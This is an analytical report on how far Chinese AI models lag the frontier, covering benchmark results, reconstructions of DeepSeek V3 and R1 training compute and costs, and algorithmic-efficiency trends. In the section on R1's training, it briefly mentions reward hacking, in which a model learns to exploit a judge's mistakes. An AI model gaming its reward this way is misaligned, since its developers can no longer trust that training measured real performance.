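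Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then partly remember the answers. Even without that, a developer can train heavily on problems like those in a well-known benchmark. Neither problem is unique to China, but a laboratory trying to prove that it has caught up has a strong reason to focus on the most closely watched tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern among open-weight models in general. They were four to six months behind the best closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

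Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, and V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek's report had left out. But DeepSeek does not seem to have inflated the results it did publish, since CAISI got the same score on GPQA-Diamond. SPAR (2026), a research project that compared developers' published scores with independent ones, found that the developers' scores were on average five percentage points higher, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. An equal bias on both sides would barely affect the measured lag. However, SPAR's comparison could not detect selective publication or scores inflated by the use of public questions. It had nothing to compare when a developer left a result out, and an independent tester who uses the same public questions will get the same inflated score.

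V4 Pro may have scored low on the held-out tests partly because it was weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions, and not only because the tests were secret. PortBench requires a long piece of practical work, and V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's cyber benchmark, whose tasks are public. CAISI grouped its nine tests into five subjects and weighted the subjects equally, which made this weakness count for more. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test in its subject, so it counted about as much as the three mathematics tests together. Another reasonable weighting would have produced a somewhat shorter lag.

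CAISI also has an interest in the answer. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Outsiders can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but they cannot check CAISI's results on PortBench. Still, CAISI has published findings that do not suit its department. In 2025 it reported that an American model of similar ability was on average 35% cheaper to use than V3.1, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

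Chinese institutions have the opposite interest. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this is nearly meaningless without the name of the test, since V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark and 34 points behind on PortBench.

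The held-out results are the better guide to what a rival's model can do with new problems, so for that purpose eight months is a more useful estimate of V4 Pro's lag than two. Benchmarks that overstate a model's ability can explain part of the surprise over DeepSeek, but the forecast was still wrong, because even the longest of these estimates, ten months, is less than half of the two years that forecasters had assumed.

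### The lag in December 2026

Later measurements mostly give shorter lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7, then two months old, but worse than the newer Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

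The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six may be due more to a change in the tests than to Chinese progress. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, when it evaluated GLM-5.2. On the seven remaining benchmarks outside cyber, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Either gap is small given the difference in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined.

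The most recent calculation, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps to one scale over time. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, the same interval that Epoch's scores give.

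By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag grows by a day every day until a better model comes out. Raschka's release-day figures are therefore close to the lowest values the lag reaches, whereas Epoch's seven months is an average over all days, including the long waits between releases. The difference between 64 days and seven months therefore doesn't show that the lag fell by two thirds. Comparing 64 days with R1's 130 days is sounder, and it suggests that the best Chinese model of late 2026 was closer to the frontier at its release than R1 had been.

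Raschka measured open-weight models, not Chinese models specifically. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024, was only 71 days behind the frontier at its release. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are available only through their developer's service. The two groups have overlapped heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. But if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese capability did not fall further behind.

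Other estimates of the lag for open-weight models are a little longer than Raschka's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. Mozilla campaigns for open software and would like the lag to be short, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

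All these measurements cover publicly available models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but did not make it available until April 2025. The released version scored 146.8 on Epoch's index, seven points more than R1. The December version may have been different, but OpenAI's real lead in January 2025 was probably larger than a comparison of R1 with o1 suggests. DeepSeek also had unreleased work, and nobody outside the company knows how far ahead of R1 it was.

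## Reconstructing the compute behind V3 and R1

Some people doubted DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. Outsiders couldn't inspect the data centre, but they could test the claim with arithmetic. Training a model of a given size on a given amount of text takes a roughly fixed number of operations, and a chip can do only a limited number per second. The claim is false if the reported chips could not have done that many operations in the reported time.

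### Counting the operations

Analysts usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much work, or four more operations.

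For V3, N is 37 billion, and an analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would overstate the compute 18-fold. The correct calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's database lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, because that work depends on the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts V3's full compute at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. That would raise the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴. The difference hardly matters for comparing countries, since Epoch allows for an error of up to a factor of three even in its most confident estimates.

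### The speed of each chip

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for V3's pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Dividing the operations by the time in seconds gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

The H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. DeepSeek's chips therefore averaged about 35% of their maximum speed, a percentage known as utilisation. Zhao and colleagues calculated 39% with attention included. Chips in a large training run always spend some time waiting for data, and Epoch gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for utilisation.

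DeepSeek would have failed this test if it had claimed a tenth as many hours, because each chip would have had to run at more than three times its 16-bit maximum, which no engineering could achieve.

DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which the H800 can process twice as fast. Measured against the chip's 8-bit maximum, utilisation falls to about 17%, though the number of operations and the hours stay the same. Epoch AI calculated 23% in January 2025 because it assumed that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later published speeds and percentages that match the faster version, so 17% is the better figure.

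A low percentage makes the claim easier to believe, because DeepSeek didn't need exceptional speed from its chips. Epoch's analyst wrote that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive. The main reason was probably communication between chips. DeepSeek spread V3's expert blocks over many chips, and each token had to travel to the chips that held the eight blocks chosen for it. Epoch estimated that if all this traffic had used the network between servers, one part of it would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by moving data while the chips were calculating and by sending more of the traffic over the links inside each server. Epoch estimated that those links were about four times as fast as the network, even on the H800.

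Nvidia has since provided an independent check. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a run of V3's design on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic, in which each chip processed 1,412 tokens per second. DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours imply 1,543. At Nvidia's speed, V3's pre-training would have taken 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported, which is close enough to make DeepSeek's figure believable. DeepSeek's slightly higher speed on chips with slower links suggests that it had tuned its software very well for this one model.

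Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the calculation also relies on token and hour counts that only DeepSeek knows. It would expose a company that understated its hours alone, but not one that understated its hours and tokens by the same factor, because the calculated speed per chip would stay the same. There is no particular sign that DeepSeek did this, and 14.8 trillion tokens is an ordinary amount for a model of V3's kind. The calculation makes DeepSeek's account of the final training run credible, but the rest of its development compute remains unknown because the calculation covers only that run.

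### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3, is a useful comparison because Meta published the same kinds of figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the formula. It is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Simon Willison, in a post quoted by InfoQ (2025), noted that training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times V3's total.

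| | V3 (pre-training) | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per second per chip | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 |

V3 needed fewer chip-hours than Meta's model because it did about an eleventh of the arithmetic for each token. The last row rules out another common explanation of its low cost, that DeepSeek's engineers got more operations per second out of each chip than Meta's did. Algorithmic efficiency explains how V3 performed so well with so little arithmetic.

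DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic doubled the maximum speed of its chips, yet they were no faster in practice than Meta's, which used 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's measurements help explain why. The large multiplications that benefit most from 8-bit numbers took up about 70% of running time for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, but less than half for V3. V3's chips spent more time on other work, such as sorting tokens and sending them to the right blocks.

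### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2, an assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour. The total includes two short stages after pre-training, in which DeepSeek taught the model to handle longer texts and then to follow instructions. DeepSeek assumed the same rental price for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
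|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: training | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $5.576 million is therefore what the final run would have cost a customer who rented the chips. It is not the price of the cluster or an amount DeepSeek actually paid. In V3's technical report, DeepSeek said it had excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it contributes, and a laboratory may run many before settling on a model. The figure also excludes salaries.

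### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. It disclosed a total of $294,000 that September, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Some news reports paired that total with the wrong amount of computing. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, for example, reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800s. That is 40,960 GPU-hours, which would cost only about $82,000 at $2 an hour.

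The paper's supplement lists the remaining costs. Before training R1, DeepSeek spent about 198 hours training the experimental R1-Zero on the same 512 chips. This was the largest item, at about $202,000. Creating examples for R1 to learn from cost another $10,000.

R1 started from the V3 base model, so the $294,000 adds to V3's cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made this clear, as did some other coverage. Together the two models cost about $5.9 million. In the supplement, DeepSeek also mentioned preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, but gave no hours or cost for them.

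### How much compute R1 took

Epoch AI's database lists R1's training compute as 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the V3 base model. Subtracting its figure for V3 leaves about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the reasoning training. DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for this training, so each chip would have had to average more than 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is above the H800's 16-bit maximum and over three times the speed DeepSeek achieved in pre-training. Reinforcement learning usually runs more slowly than pre-training because the model generates its answers one token at a time.

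The 6 × 10²³ figure probably comes from Epoch's January 2025 estimate of 6.1 × 10²³, made before DeepSeek had disclosed how many answers R1-Zero produced at each training step. Epoch assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, based on an earlier DeepSeek paper, and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in its calculation. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the actual numbers as 32 questions with 16 answers each. R1-Zero therefore produced 512 answers per step, compared with the 65,536 Epoch had assumed.

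Epoch's assumptions implied that R1-Zero generated about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Even if every answer had reached the cap, R1-Zero would have generated only about 0.2 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek's chip-hours are therefore the better guide, and the database's figure for R1 is too high. If the chips had worked as fast as they did in pre-training, 147,000 hours would have yielded 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the true amount was probably lower. That puts R1's total, including V3, between 3.3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The correction barely affects a comparison of R1 with American models, but it lowers reasoning training's share of the total from 15% to about 5% at most. A laboratory that already had a model as good as V3 and knew the method could add R1's reasoning ability with very little extra compute.

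### How people misread the costs

In January 2025, headlines gave the cost of V3 as about $6 million. SemiAnalysis objected that this was like quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. The figure was the rental value of one successful run, but readers compared it with the budgets of American companies, which also cover data centres, staff, experiments and failed runs. Epoch's analyst noticed that people were also confusing V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

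News reports also compared DeepSeek's costs with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CTV News quoted him as saying that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman gave no breakdown, so the figure may cover more than the final training run. OpenAI also trained GPT-4, its leading model at the time, on older chips. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times V3's compute. At V3's cost per operation, that much compute would cost about $32 million. A large part of the apparent gap between the two companies therefore reflects newer hardware, 8-bit arithmetic and different accounting.

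The confusion returned in September with the R1 figure of $294,000, which was DeepSeek's reported cost of adding reasoning to a model it already had. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared that figure with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a new frontier model could eventually cost more than $100 billion, and described the forecast as apparently "completely shot down".

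A fair comparison uses the same GPU price and the same stage of work for both models. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as training V3. That is a large saving, but it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI has found that final runs account for a minority of AI companies' spending on research and development compute.

DeepSeek's figures also show that a company with only legally purchased chips could have completed V3's final run. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the export restrictions took effect. An analyst who knew in late 2023 that a Chinese company had 2,048 H800s could have estimated its available compute by multiplying the number of chips by a typical speed per chip and by three months. The result, about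 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is more than V3 needed.

The chip shortage did limit DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had designed V3's cluster network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Forecasters who expected Chinese training runs to be smaller than American ones were right about V3, which used only a thirtieth of the compute set as the Biden administration's reporting threshold. But they wrongly assumed that a run of that size could not produce a model so close to the frontier.

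## Correcting for algorithmic efficiency

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the compute that analysts usually estimate for GPT-4 and about an eleventh of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The difference reflects algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Forecasters could have corrected their estimates in advance if V3 was about as efficient as the general trend predicted for late 2024, but they would have needed information specific to DeepSeek if V3 was far more efficient than the trend.

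### How DeepSeek got more from its chips

Most layers of V3 contain 256 specialised blocks, called routed experts, and one shared expert that processes every token. A small component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues compare V3's 250 billion training operations per token with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, which uses all its parameters for every token.

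A router can start sending too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for this to the training objective, but the penalty also interferes with training the model to predict text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a method that relies much less on this penalty. After each training step, the software slightly lowered the scores of experts that had received too many tokens and raised the scores of those that had received too few.

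The comparison with Llama exaggerates what this design saves, because a conventional model would not need 405 billion parameters to match V3. Researchers prefer to measure the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates, based on earlier studies, that a mixture of experts provides about a twofold gain. If that holds for V3, most of its elevenfold advantage over Llama came from something else, such as better training data.

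DeepSeek also used multi-token prediction. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token at each position in a text. V3 had an extra module that also predicted the token after that, so the model learned more from each position. In DeepSeek's trials on smaller models, this raised scores on most benchmarks. After training, the module can draft a second token for the main model to check. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepted 80% to 90% of these drafts, which made V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

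Besides speeding up the chip, 8-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so one very large number in a calculation can force the small ones to be rounded away. DeepSeek reduced this error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. A group was 128 numbers for the data passing through the network and a 128-by-128 block for the parameters. The H800 also drops digits when it adds many 8-bit products, so DeepSeek did part of the addition at higher precision. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit training.

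DeepSeek wrote scheduling software called DualPipe to reduce the delay caused by the H800's links, which Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DualPipe split the training data into small batches and fed them through the chain of chips from both ends. While a chip calculated on one batch, the data for another was in transit. However, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication instead of the model's own arithmetic.

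DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the links. It divided the experts into eight groups, put each group on its own server, and let each token use experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network only once per server, so the limit halved the worst-case traffic. DeepSeek's later models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keep the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction but drop the limit on servers. The limit probably accommodated the hardware without improving the model's quality.

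The last technique, compressed attention, mainly helps when the model is running. As a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in the chip's memory to avoid recalculating them. With long texts, reading this record can take longer than the arithmetic. Earlier remedies made parts of the attention mechanism share their records, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the resulting models performed less well. DeepSeek instead trained its models to compress the record. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token and Llama 3.1 405B stores 516, so the record for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, compared with the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H800 chip.

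| Technique | Less arithmetic for the same capability? | Faster training on H800s? | Cheaper to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Yes | No, it adds traffic between chips | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| 8-bit numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overlapping and limited routing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed attention | Hardly | Mainly in reinforcement learning | Yes |

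An analyst has to keep these savings separate. An estimate based on the number of chips should allow for 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping, because they affect how many operations the chips complete. V3's training compute in FLOP already includes those operations, so adjusting it for the same savings would count them twice.

### How R1 learned from checkable answers

R1's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in DeepSeek's 2024 paper on a mathematics model. It simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimization, by removing the critic, a second network trained to predict how well the model will do. The older method favours answers that beat the critic's prediction. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the critic is often as large as the model. For a model of V3's size, a critic's parameters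 would take up 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H800s.

GRPO removes the critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, as in R1-Zero's training, and the group's average reward replaces the critic's prediction. An answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below that average. GRPO also limits how much the model can gain from changing any token's probability in one update, and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

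If only one of 16 answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The correct answer then has an advantage of +3.9 and each wrong one has −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all 16 answers are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns almost nothing from the question.

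The method therefore works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning started to work for language models partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward by themselves.

DeepSeek used simple rules as the judge because it found that a neural network in that role may suffer from "reward hacking", in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the first version of the R1 paper, quotes this finding. DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible steps as a chess program does, but abandoned both methods.

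Rules cannot be used to judge an essay, however. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, DeepSeek used neural networks to judge helpfulness and safety in R1's final stage. By then DeepSeek had trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, which made the model's reasoning more robust.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from ordinary to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The estimate is based on early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics benchmarks. If it applies to R1, R1 performed on such tasks like an ordinary model trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although DeepSeek had added at most about 5% to V3's training compute. Part of this gain requires more compute each time the model is used, because R1 writes much longer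 answers.

The method also spread quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several groups that had applied GRPO with similar rules, some to models with only 1.5 billion or 3 billion parameters.

### The trend in algorithmic efficiency

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results, published between 2012 and 2023, on two long-established tests of text prediction, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Over 12 years, 18 such halvings reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 262,000. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025)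 used the same trend to put DeepSeek's advances in context.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers a much broader range of tests, estimates about sixfold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold a year once training after the main stage is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a more cautious range of two- to sixfold.

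Controlled experiments give lower figures. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using publicly known methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they reduced it 1.57-fold a year. However, V3 used about 340,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, which used 10¹⁹ FLOP.

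| Estimate | Saving per year | Halving time | Predicted saving over 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 2.2-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 3.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 6.2-fold |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 6 months | 11-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 23-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 56-fold |

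Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 25. One reason is that the statistical studies have few models whose compute and capability are both known. They also tend to assume that all developers are equally efficient at a given date, which DeepSeek calls into question. Epoch AI notes that tenfold progress a year would make V3 about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and doubts that the two designs differ enough to explain that.

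Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the savings by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an older type of network, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

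Gundlach and colleagues propose that some advances save more compute as training runs grow. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolated from these results to the scale of training runs in 2023 and estimated that advances had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving came from the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. This is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the estimates extend to about 10²³.

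If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the eight-month halving is a poor basis for projections. Developers had already adopted both of the big advances by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, so the trend from 2012 to 2023 did not guarantee similar savings over the next 21 months.

### V3 against the trend

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. V3 came out 21 months later and took 3.4 × 10²⁴, or 6.2 times less. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it also falls by a factor of 6.2 over 21 months (2.625 halvings), so V3 was exactly on trend by this comparison.

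The result changes completely with a different American model:

| Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | Months before V3 | Actual saving | Saving predicted by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 21 | 6.2-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 6 | 8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (published) | 5 | 11-fold | 1.5-fold |

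The exact match with GPT-4 is partly luck. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, and if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the implied halving time could be anywhere from five to 20 months. The comparison also understates V3's efficiency, because V3 was a better model than GPT-4 and DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with less compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a rough correction possible. On its scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o, which V3 roughly equalled, scores 1.77. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, so the difference represents just under four months of progress. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, effective compute grew 14-fold a year, or about 2.3-fold over that period. V3's total saving over GPT-4 would then be 6.2 × 2.3, or about 14-fold, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability halved every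 five and a half months. That is faster than the central estimate of Ho and colleagues but within their confidence interval.

The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies a halving every two months, but it is much weaker evidence because Epoch AI inferred Sonnet's compute from benchmark scores. V3 also trailed Sonnet on some tasks. Even if Sonnet took only a third of the estimated compute, the halving time would be about four months, so the comparison is still some evidence that V3 was ahead of the trend.

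Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B avoids guesswork, because Meta published its model's training compute and V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek was clearly far more efficient than Meta in 2024. But Meta had deliberately chosen a conventional dense design over a mixture of experts, and its model may have been less efficient than the best American ones. Over five or six months, differences between two companies can easily outweigh what the whole field has learned. The 21-month comparison is less affected by such differences, so it is the better test of the trend.

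Ho and colleagues published the eight-month trend in March 2024, nine months before V3 came out. A forecaster who applied it to GPT-4 at the time should have expected that someone could match GPT-4 with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. V3 exceeded that expectation, but not by so much that it must have relied on a secret breakthrough. None of the comparisons shows whether DeepSeek was more efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic at the time, because neither company has published how much compute it used to train its 2024 models.

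An analyst cannot credit V3's whole compute saving over GPT-4 to the engineering in its technical report. According to industry reports, GPT-4 was also a mixture-of-experts model, so that design may explain little of the difference. Data may explain more, but DeepSeek disclosed little about V3's training text beyond its size. Some of the saving could also have come from learning from other companies' models, a contribution that the usual compute figures leave out.

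### Whether efficiency helps the leader as much as the follower

Better algorithms are available to more than one country. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model over time, which also benefits the developer with the largest budget.

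Suppose an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese one, and both become three times as efficient. The Chinese company can now build a model that used to take three times its compute. The American company gains by the same factor, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten. On this reasoning, V3 demonstrated the access effect, and the leaders would be expected to use the same advances to move further ahead.

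The lag in months still gets shorter, which is easy to miss. A follower trying to match last year's American model can use this year's algorithms. If both sides improve at the same rate, the expected capability lag in years is:

L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g × a)

R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, g is the yearly growth factor of the leader's compute, and a is the factor by which better algorithms reduce compute requirements each year. Epoch AI's trend lines for January 2025 give R ≈ 8.4 and g = 4.8. With no algorithmic progress (a = 1), the lag is about 16 months, which equals the compute lag apart from rounding. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of a = 2.8, the lag falls to ten months. It is under eight months if a = 6, and between six and seven months if a = 10.

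Ordinary algorithmic progress, shared by all developers, can therefore account for much of the gap between Epoch's two-year compute lag and the average capability lag of seven months. Reading the compute lag as a capability lag ignores this progress. R1's lag of just over four months is harder to explain this way, because the compute needed for a given capability would have to fall nearly 80-fold a year. DeepSeek must have had some further advantage, or the measured lag must be too short.

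The formula assumes that both sides have the same algorithms, and Pilz and colleagues list several reasons why they may not. Leading companies have become reluctant to publish their advances, so a follower may have to rediscover them. DeepSeek, by contrast, described its methods in detail, which let American companies with far more chips adopt any they lacked. This difference in openness should favour the leader.

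Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms, which may also favour the leader. But this matters less for DeepSeek than for a university laboratory. V3's training compute was more than 200 times the level at which Gundlach's team estimated the gains for 2023, so DeepSeek was large enough to benefit fully from the transformer and from better-balanced training.

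Other advances help the follower more. DeepSeek's methods for hiding slow communication help most when a company has slow links, so an American laboratory with H100s had less to gain from them. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a follower catches up when performance reaches a ceiling, because further improvements then do little for the leader. Benchmarks on which every good model scores above 90% have such a ceiling, even if the tasks people want done do not.

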